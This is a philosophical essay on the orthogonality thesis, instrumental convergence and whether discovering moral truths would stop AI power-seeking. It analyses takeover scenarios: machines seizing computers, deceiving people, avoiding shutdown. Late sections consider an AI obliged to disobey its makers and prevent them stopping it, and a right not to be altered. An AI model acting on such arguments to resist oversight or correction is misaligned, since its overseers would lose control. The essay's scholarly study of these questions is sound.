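Korsgaard (1997) argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that we can't be required to take the means to our ends unless there are also ends we are required to have. If so, and if nothing requires anyone to want digits of pi, the pi machine would violate no requirement by leaving the world's computers alone.

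David Hume held that reason only discovers what is true or false. Desires and actions are neither, so they can't be contrary to reason. Finlay defends this view with two tests for a command of reason. It must be possible to disobey the command, and it must be reasonable to expect us to obey it. He then tries to word the rule that we should take the means to our ends so that it passes both tests.

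Finlay concludes that people should either intend what they believe to be the necessary means to their end or stop intending the end. The simpler rule "If you want something, do what it takes" is unreasonable. Suppose a man plans to give his wife a sapphire ring and finds that he could get one only by stealing it. Rationality shouldn't require him to steal, so the rule must let him give up the plan. The rule also shouldn't cover everything people want, only what they intend. Someone who longs for world peace, but believes that only killing half the world's population could bring it about, needn't stop longing for it.

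That rule is reasonable, but Finlay argues that nobody can break it, because to intend an end is to intend to do what will bring it about. The rule would then be a truth of logic rather than a command of reason. Suppose a smoker has resolved never to smoke again, starting now, and then knowingly lights a cigarette. Finlay can't imagine that the smoker still has the same intention. The smoker must have dropped it or replaced it with another, such as making this cigarette the last.

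In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard criticised the idea that principles of reason merely describe how people's judgements affect their motives. On that view, "you ought to see a dentist" means only that you would be motivated to go if you understood what was at stake. The "ought" is the same as in "she left the office an hour ago, so she ought to be home by now". We might also predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticised, but nobody would conclude that reason requires them to.

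This is a serious objection to treating a prediction as a norm, but the convergence thesis needs only the prediction. Korsgaard accepts that we can reliably predict that people will be motivated to take the means to their ends. She compares the principles of reason to the rules of English grammar, which both guide English speakers and describe what they do. A linguist can predict that a speaker will say "two mice" without deciding whether grammar has any authority over us. A chess program will take an undefended queen if its calculations favour the move, whether or not it has obligations.

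Finlay's truth of logic wouldn't be enough to support the prediction, because it covers only means that the agent believes to be necessary, and power seldom is necessary. The pi machine could keep computing digits with the computers it already has, so it will gather more only if it tends to choose better means over adequate ones. That tendency depends on how people built or trained it. If the machine often failed to take the best means, the prediction would be wrong about it, but the reason would be how the machine works, not the absence of a norm.

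### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions a different part of Bostrom's argument, the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin argues that none of philosophers' existing accounts of what it means to promote a goal supports this premise.

The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. But more likely than what? Suppose a lecturer called Artie wants tenure, a permanent university post. There is an 88 per cent chance that Artie will publish regularly, a 10 per cent chance of publishing now and then, and a 2 per cent chance of never publishing. The chances of tenure in these three cases are 95, 75 and 0.1 per cent. Before Artie decides, the overall chance is therefore

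0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.91

If we measure from that baseline, publishing occasionally damages Artie's prospects, because it lowers the chance from 91 to 75 per cent. That seems wrong, since publishing occasionally is far better than never publishing. Measuring from what would happen if the agent did nothing also fails, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to get what one wants. For example, an applicant might get a job only if they don't pester the committee.

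In *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, Sharadin and Dellsén propose that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Publishing occasionally promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

Sharadin argues that this makes Bostrom's conclusion much less frightening. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he will probably do better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This should worry his neighbours only if those are likely to be his only choices. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources would help with almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but an agent will rarely have to choose between the two. Sharadin suggests that we could prevent such choices by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. The relevant comparison is between extreme and moderate resources, and for many goals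 extreme resources are no more helpful. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

Another account holds that an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the agent wants. An agent that wants to count all the sand on a beach promotes its goal each time it counts a grain. Buying a thousand counting machines would not in itself advance the count, so on this account too, acquiring resources doesn't generally promote goals.

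An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need to settle what promotion is. It compares each act with all the alternatives, so it needs no baseline and doesn't mistake an act that is better than nothing for the best one. If taking a moderate amount of resources has the highest expected utility, the agent will take a moderate amount. Sharadin's warning applies to people who argue from the usefulness of resources without comparing all the alternatives.

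Sharadin also denies that goals without limit, such as computing pi, settle the matter. Like Gallow, he points out that something worth having may not be worth pursuing, and he adds that trying to get extreme resources can fail in worse ways than trying to get moderate ones. None of this introduces a premise about value, since whether a million dollars would help someone buy gum, for example, is a factual question.

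### Convergence without agreement

A moral realist might compare agents that all come to seek power with the astronomers who independently report the same new star. But the astronomers would be unlikely to make their reports if there were no star, whereas agents would seek power whether or not it was good, because it would be useful to them either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that power is good in itself, and expects 90 per cent of agents to seek it in either case. After seeing an agent seek power, the chance should be

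(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2

which is what it was before. Agents that wanted power after it had lost every use would be harder to explain, but the processes by which means become ends could explain some of them too.

*Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft about the distant future, distinguishes two ways very different civilisations might come to have the same preferences. They might all arrive at roughly the correct ones, or they might undergo what the draft calls "power convergence" and end up with preferences suited to something like economic power or population size, which have little to do with what is correct. An observer who saw only that the civilisations had become alike couldn't tell which had happened.

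The draft cites Michael Smith, who argued that claims about what we have reason to do can be true only if fully rational creatures would converge in their desires. But the argument for power is about what would be useful to creatures given the goals they already have, not what they would want if they became fully rational.

Agents that all seek power may also disagree about who should have it. For example, a rival to the pi machine might want digits of *e*, which also never run out, and each machine would want the same computers for itself.

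| Who gets the computers | Utility for the pi machine | Utility for the *e* machine |
|---|---|---|
| The pi machine | 10 | 0 |
| The *e* machine | 0 | 10 |
| Each gets half | 5 | 5 |

Each machine wants the computers for itself, so in one sense they have the same goal. But they rank the outcomes in opposite orders and can't both get what they want. Their case differs from that of two astronomers who report the same star, who share a belief and can both be right.

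If each machine had discovered that power was good no matter who held it, the pi machine would have some reason to be pleased when its rival got the computers, but it has none. A realist could say instead that power is good *for* whoever has it. Both machines could accept that power helps its holder, but this only means that power is useful, and it gives neither machine a reason to let the other have the computers.

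Machines that stimulate themselves have less to fight over, since each could have the maximum number in its own register. They still wouldn't share a value, because each would care about the number in the other's register only where it affected its own.

### Wanting and liking

Pressing a lever for self-stimulation doesn't show that an animal feels pleasure. Many people think that pleasure is good in itself, and if rats, people and machines all gave up everything else for it, perhaps they would be recognising its value. Self-stimulation might then be better evidence about value than power-seeking.

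The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, which makes an animal approach something and work to get it, from *liking*, which is the pleasure of having it. Researchers can look for signs of liking in a rat's face, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their brains stop seeking food and starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips at sugar. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make rats eat much more, even though they show no more signs of enjoying the food.

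Olds's rats may therefore have wanted the current intensely without enjoying it much. Korsgaard's example of addiction shows that a person can also want something without judging it to be good. She ridicules the theory that a heroin addict doesn't "really want" heroin because it will make him unhappy. He plainly wants it, even if he would readily say that it is bad for him.

Even if the rats did enjoy the current, we would need a further premise to conclude that their pleasure was good. That premise could come from the view, favoured in the draft on moral convergence, that once you experience certain states, you can see that they are good. If agents stimulated themselves because experience had taught them this, their convergence would be some evidence about value. But the argument for wireheading applies just as well to the chess robot that adds to its register, even if the robot feels nothing.

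### Power as the aim of every action

The philosopher Paul Katsafanas comes closer than anyone discussed so far to making power a real value for every agent. He defends a form of *constitutivism*, the view that we can derive what agents have reason to do from what makes something an action. A chess player, for example, has reason to checkmate the opponent because aiming at checkmate is part of playing chess. If some aim were likewise part of every action, everyone who acted would have a reason to fulfil it, whatever else they wanted.

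Drawing on Nietzsche's idea of a will to power, Katsafanas argues that every action has two such aims. One is *agential activity*, which an agent achieves if she approves of what she is doing and would still approve if she knew more about her motives. The other is *power*, which he defines as encountering and overcoming resistance while pursuing other ends. Someone who chooses a hard climb or crossword over an easy one seeks power in this sense.

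Silk, in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, a review of Katsafanas's book of that title, reconstructs the main argument like this:

1. Whenever you act, you aim to approve of your action in full knowledge of what caused it.
2. A will to power is among the causes of every action.
3. So by acting at all, you commit yourself to approving of the will to power.
4. If you approve of an aim, you can't justify fulfilling it less than fully.
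5. So by acting, you commit yourself to seeking as much power as possible.

Silk finds gaps in this argument. You can approve of an action without approving of all its causes. A man may be glad that he founded a charity even though he did it partly out of spite towards his brother. You can also aim at something under one description without aiming at it under every other. If you aim to help the neediest person in the world, and that person happens to be your worst enemy, it doesn't follow that you aim to help your enemy. Silk also rejects the inference that an agent would seek as much power as possible, because someone can reasonably want to make money without wanting to make as much as they can.

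The claim that every action aims at resistance is surprising. Katsafanas argues that even a man watching an undemanding comedy on television must pay attention, hold himself up on the couch and resist the desire to do something else. Silk replies that the man may meet these small resistances without aiming at them. Katsafanas also argues that an action which doesn't seem to aim at resistance may be part of a larger one that does, as moving a pen is part of writing a difficult paper. But everything a person does is part of living a life, and most people want to overcome some obstacles during their lives. If being part of such a life were enough, the theory would be true of every action, but only trivially.

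David Enoch's "shmagency" objection is aimed at constitutivism in general. Even if Katsafanas is right about what counts as an action, someone could say that they don't care about being an agent and will be a *shmagent* instead, a being that behaves much as agents do but lacks the aim of overcoming resistance. They could then ask why they should care that what they do isn't "action". If they need a reason to be an agent, that reason must come from somewhere other than the aim of action.

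Constitutivists usually reply that agency isn't optional. A chess player can quit the game, but anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so is already acting as one. Some add that the question makes no sense from outside agency and is easy to answer from inside it. Enoch responds that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to win it. If kidnappers forced you to play chess, you could move the pieces without caring who won.

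The reply also seems weaker for machines than for people. Perhaps human beings can't help seeking resistance, because of their drives. But an engineer could build a machine that planned, learned and pursued digits of pi by the easiest route. Katsafanas could deny that this machine was an agent in his sense, but it would still take the computers.

Being committed to valuing power is also different from power's being valuable. Silk observes that constitutivist arguments may justify our belief that power is valuable without explaining what makes it so. Katsafanas doesn't think power has value independently of human activity. His theory would therefore give every human agent a reason to seek power without making power good in the sense moral realists usually mean.

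In any case, his "power" is very different from control of resources, and the two often conflict. A cable car gives a climber a surer way to the summit, and so more power to bring about what she wants, but it removes nearly all the resistance. Omohundro's chess robot would choose the weakest opponents it could find in order to win more games, whereas an agent that wanted to overcome resistance would look for strong ones. An agent that controlled the whole world would have the most power in the usual sense and might have almost nothing left to overcome.

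This difference doesn't make Katsafanas's kind of power safe for other people. Silk borrows the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, a dictator's son who wholeheartedly shares his father's cruel values. People who fought back against JoJo would give him more resistance to overcome.

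## Whether discovering moral truths would change what an intelligent agent wants

Suppose that moral realism is true, and that one moral truth is that nobody should take people's homes to make room for computers. The pi machine would leave the homes alone only if it discovered this truth and the discovery changed what it wanted. People can fail at either step. Some slave owners may never have seen anything wrong with slavery, while others may have known it was wrong and kept their slaves for the income.

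*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for a hopeful combination of three claims: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. The third claim requires more than moral truths having a slight influence on the agent. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* includes the possibility that most intelligent beings have a part that discovers moral facts and cares about them but has to compromise with the rest of the mind.

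*Moral internalism* is the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

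### The case for orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis would be easy to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A machine could then believe every moral truth and not act on any of them because it lacked the desire to. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

Even if moral beliefs can motivate an agent, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, as when a father believes he should give more to famine relief but spends the money on his son's piano lessons. A highly intelligent agent also might not acquire the moral beliefs that would motivate it. Or a machine might make excellent plans but work so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. Finally, it may be impossible to fully understand a moral truth without acting on it, but an agent could be superb at planning and still lack some faculty that full understanding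 requires.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis by considering which designs would have to be impossible if it were false. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He then imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited computing power, that has one of the remaining goals and tries to design an AI that could exist in our world and pursue that goal. The agent itself could not exist, but if it could design such an AI, then that AI is possible.

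Anyone who thinks no highly intelligent AI could have the goal of making paperclips must therefore hold that this designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society would fail even after a million years of well-funded effort, that no course of rewards could train such an AI, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. They must even hold that a rich society that badly wanted paperclips could not pursue them effectively, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. To remove any moral objection to the design work, he supposes that a truthful and powerful being promises never to use the AI, and will destroy the society if it fails to design one.

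A realist could reply that the designers would fail, because any AI clever enough would see that paperclips weren't worth making and stop making them. But Armstrong also describes a system that makes this reply difficult, in which a calculator predicts the consequences of actions and an obedient machine acts on its advice. The calculator only has to work out which action would produce the most paperclips, and that is a factual question whatever the moral truths are.

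*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* objects that Armstrong refutes only an extreme alternative to the orthogonality thesis, the view that every superintelligence people designed would have one of a small set of goals. Very few combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible, while some are far more likely than others. A shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order, but that is too unlikely to plan for. Armstrong treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

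Some critics think that intelligence and values develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that real agents will have goals drawn at random, but it doesn't show that their goals will be good, since a fox learns about hens in order to eat them.

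Dung observes that researchers can already train a system to be very good at maximising almost any reward, even a meaningless one such as a game score earned by moving in circles. He assumes that the reward determines the system's final goal, which Turner would dispute. He also leaves open whether simple rewards could train an agent to handle the full range of real-world problems. If only certain rewards could do so, highly capable agents could have only certain goals.

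### Seeing that pleasure is good

The most direct argument against orthogonality starts from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, he would see that pain is just as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day, and he would start to care. In the same way, a mind millions of times more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and it would pursue pleasure.

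The argument assumes moral realism, since there must be moral truths for the agent to discover. It also assumes that great intelligence is general. A machine able to take over the world would know calculus and that no bachelor is married, though nobody learns these things by observing the world. It would be odd if facts about value were the only ones it couldn't grasp.

Defenders of the argument think it proves little that we can imagine a brilliant machine that goes on making paperclips. We can also imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, yet we would still expect a more intelligent mind to accept evolution. Defenders also don't expect a built-in desire for paperclips to survive reflection, since people have reasoned their way out of some inborn aversions, and an agent that had once felt pleasure could compare it with paperclips directly. A machine that couldn't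 feel anything might try to become conscious, just as people might try a new feeling if a great many aliens said it was the best thing there was.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that the paperclip machine is supposed to master moral philosophy in order to deceive people, yet never use what it has learned to question its own goal. He thinks this is possible but not obvious. The argument supports similar doubt about the orthogonality thesis. One of its defenders gives moral realism an 85 per cent chance of being true, but still gives the orthogonality thesis close to a 50 per cent chance.

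The comparison with calculus seems to be the weakest step. A machine that got its calculus wrong would see its rockets miss, but one that failed to see the value of pleasure would make just as many paperclips, so it would have no failed plan to learn from. Logic wouldn't necessarily help either. The man with the odd view of Tuesdays doesn't contradict himself, as someone who believes in a married bachelor does. He knows that the pain will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. If his preference is irrational even though it rests on no such mistake, getting better at finding these mistakes needn't change it.

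If the argument works anyway and the machine comes to want pleasure, what it does next depends on whose pleasure it wants. If it has discovered that pleasure is good whoever feels it, it will try to fill the world with pleasure. Bostrom calls the ideal material for this *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so the machine would want to turn our atoms into hedonium. If it has discovered only that its own pleasure is good for it, it will stimulate itself. Defenders of the argument expect it to care about everyone, because they think the line between oneself and others is arbitrary. But the philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought reason alone could not decide between one's own good and everybody's.

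If a larger mind could feel more pleasure, a selfish machine might want as much matter as the generous one, to build one enormous mind instead of billions of small ones, so it would not necessarily be easier for people to live with. Neither machine would behave quite like the chess robot that adds to its register, because a high number would be worthless to them if nobody felt any pleasure. The argument therefore gives reason to expect wireheading only in agents that can feel pleasure, or become able to, and that care mainly about their own.

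Bostrom suggests a compromise that Häggström quotes, in which the Milky Way remains a preserve for people and animals and nearly all the rest of the accessible universe becomes hedonium. With a hundred billion other galaxies available, the preserve would reduce the possible pleasure by about a hundred-billionth. A machine that cared only about total pleasure would still refuse, unless people could make it agree.

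### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for an AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. It has two premises:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. The orthogonality thesis is true, so such an AI could have almost any goal.

They think the premise about control is plausible only for *general intelligence*, the kind people have, which includes stepping back from a task to ask what matters. They think the premise about goals is plausible only for *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. If so, the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, and the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

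Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can look beyond a game to find ways of winning should be unable to ask whether winning is worth it. Their example is a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who fear such a program suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everybody would improve its chances. Yet they seem to assume it could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, even though a program that thinks about the off switch has already looked beyond the board. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may look beyond the game, realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

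Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would help it reject the idea. The Go program could consider whether killing everybody would be bad in itself. It would conclude that the killing would not be, because by its standards an outcome is bad only if it contains fewer wins. A machine that wants paperclips would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, much as Omohundro's robot counted chess games, so it would nearly always keep the goal it had.

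This reply assumes that "bad" can only mean bad by the machine's own goal, which a realist denies. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, it had never wanted only paperclips. It had wanted to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it takes for granted that a superintelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

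Müller and Cannon point out that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. But people start with many goals, and they often revise one because it conflicts with another. For example, a banker who leaves his job when his daughter falls ill already cared about her. An agent that wanted only paperclips would have no other goal to weigh against them. The comparison with people may therefore apply better to a trained network with many loosely connected motives than to a machine with a single goal. Even then, reflection might make the network's goals more consistent without making them good.

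### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning and write the best papers on ethics. The orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants, so it allows for a machine that always knows what it ought to do but doesn't care about doing it. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested, partly because psychopaths have some cognitive deficits, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If he is right, intelligent machines without moral abilities may be unlikely, but Dung would still distinguish having those abilities from wanting to use them.

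Dung argues that moral internalism doesn't rule out a machine that knows what is right and doesn't care. Most internalists accept that there could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and never feels any inclination to follow it. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could likewise say that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

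An internalist could add that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgements has missed some truths, and so doesn't deserve to be called superintelligent. Even if so, it would be no worse at producing paperclips or defeating people who tried to stop it. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and can be outweighed by other motives.

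In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful about machines becoming moral, but she agrees that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it. We can praise or blame agents only because they can do wrong. She thinks an agent with good values might keep them willingly, and imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward. But the same reasoning applies to bad values. If someone offered the paperclip machine a pill that would give it a conscience, it would refuse because it would then make fewer paperclips.

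Even if internalism is false, a moral discovery could change what an agent does if the agent already wanted to do whatever was right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people will reach a very good future, distinguishes this from wanting particular things that happen to be right. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she learns that something else is better, she will switch to it if she wants to do what is best, but not if she simply wants to help the poor. Wanting to do whatever is right is a final goal like any other, so the orthogonality thesis allows for it, and knowing moral truths would help the agent achieve it. But the agent would have to get that goal from its makers or its training, because intelligence needn't supply it.

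### Agreement without moral realism

Intelligent agents might come to agree about morality even if there were no moral truths to discover. According to the *convergent morality thesis*, more than a tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would want roughly the same things if they could reflect under ideal conditions. One proponent gives the thesis about a 75 per cent chance of being true, without much confidence in the number.

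The main evidence that discovering moral truths would change what an agent wants comes from people. When we change our moral views after reflection, we can often give reasons that would have persuaded our earlier selves. We also tend to move towards the views of people who have thought long and hard about a question. If reflection brings the moral views of people from different cultures closer together, it might do the same for some alien minds, especially those that also evolved to live in societies.

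Sekatskaya compares such agreement to convergent evolution, which gave sharks and dolphins similar bodies because both have to swim. Any social species is likely to have a rule against killing members of one's own group, because groups without such a rule tend to die out. But a rule that spreads because it is useful may only be a means shared by societies with different goals. A society that loved paperclips and a society that loved staples might both forbid theft because thieves slow down production, and still want to turn the same steel into different things. An AI that could rewrite itself might also drop its cooperative values once it no longer needed others' cooperation.

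Forethought raises the same doubt about present agreement among people. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, partly because they help with many other things. Once people have as much of these as they can use, their final goals will matter more. Someone who wants the most pleasant life possible may aim for unchanging bliss. That will look poor to someone who wants a life full of satisfied preferences, because a person in unchanging bliss might have few preferences left.

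The essay also compares moral reflection to a walk in which people set off together in slightly different directions. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after a hundred miles. People who have reflected only a little may therefore agree much more than they would after reflecting for a very long time. This assumes that nothing pulls them back together, which is false if the convergent morality thesis is true.

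*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* describes a more modest idea, *Schelling goodness*, through a game in which very different intelligent beings try to give the same answer to a moral question by working out what the others would say. They might succeed, but an agent can predict a common answer without caring about it, as a visitor can know which side of the road people drive on and still prefer the other.

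The convergent morality thesis and the orthogonality thesis could both be true, for example if one possible mind in ten would come to share our values and the rest would not. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals while the agent reflects. If orthogonality is true, the goal could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it always ends up in the one right place. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, some much better for people than others. Designers would then need to start an agent near a good one, but they wouldn't have to get its values exactly right.

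### Power as a means to good ends

A machine that discovered the moral truth and acted on it would still find power useful. If it wanted to prevent suffering, it could prevent more with money, laboratories and political influence, and it couldn't prevent any once it was switched off. Sekatskaya adds that if its makers' instructions conflicted with the morality it had discovered, it would have a duty to disobey them. It would then have a reason to make sure its makers couldn't stop it.

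The actions an agent would take to get power would depend on its moral view. Standard *consequentialism* judges actions by their results, so it recommends a dangerous action whenever that action has the best expected results. *Deontology* holds that some kinds of action are wrong for reasons that don't come mainly from their results. In its strict form, some prohibitions have no exceptions. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes a moderate form, in which the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for helping them, but enough benefit can still outweigh a harm.

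Suppose the machine could gain power by killing 1,000 people, and could then save ten million lives that would otherwise be lost.

| Moral view | May it kill the 1,000? |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Yes |
| Moderate deontology, with a death it causes counting as 1,000 lives saved | Yes, because 10 million is more than 1 million |
| Moderate deontology, with a death it causes counting as 100,000 lives saved | No, because 10 million is less than 100 million |
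| Strict deontology, with an absolute ban on killing | No |

Any consideration with finite weight is outweighed if the stakes are high enough, and an agent that expected to shape the whole future would think the stakes were very high.

Giving harm extra weight can itself be dangerous. D'Alessandro points out that having a child brings about both the pains and the pleasures of that child's life. If causing harm is permissible only when the benefits are vastly greater, and the pleasures of an ordinary life are not vastly greater than its pains, then having children is wrong. A machine that accepted this might conclude that it would be better if there were no more people.

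Most deontologists would tell the machine not to kill would-be parents to stop them from having children, because each agent is responsible for avoiding wrongdoing itself. But the machine might expect people to use it to help create enormous numbers of new beings, for example by settling other galaxies. Some philosophers hold that we should commit a smaller wrong to avoid committing a much larger one later. By that rule, painlessly disabling about 10¹⁰ people now would be better than later helping to create 10²³ beings. A stricter rule would forbid any wrongdoing in the process, but might still allow the machine to sterilise everybody if it judged this permissible.

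Absolute bans avoid some of these conclusions but are hard to apply to risks. Almost any action has a tiny chance of killing someone, so a machine that had to avoid all such risks could do almost nothing. If the ban covers only actions above a certain level of risk, someone has to choose the level. D'Alessandro adds that if a machine were forced to exceed a simple threshold, the rule would give it no basis for choosing between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

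A ban on killing doesn't limit power itself. A machine that never killed, stole or lied could still buy most of the world's computers and make itself indispensable to every government. To rule this out, a moral view would have to give people a claim to run their own affairs even when the machine could run them better. The mutual respect for autonomy that Sekatskaya hopes for might include such a claim, but she would also give AI agents a right not to be altered without their consent. The machine would then have by right some of the security that Omohundro's robot would fight for.
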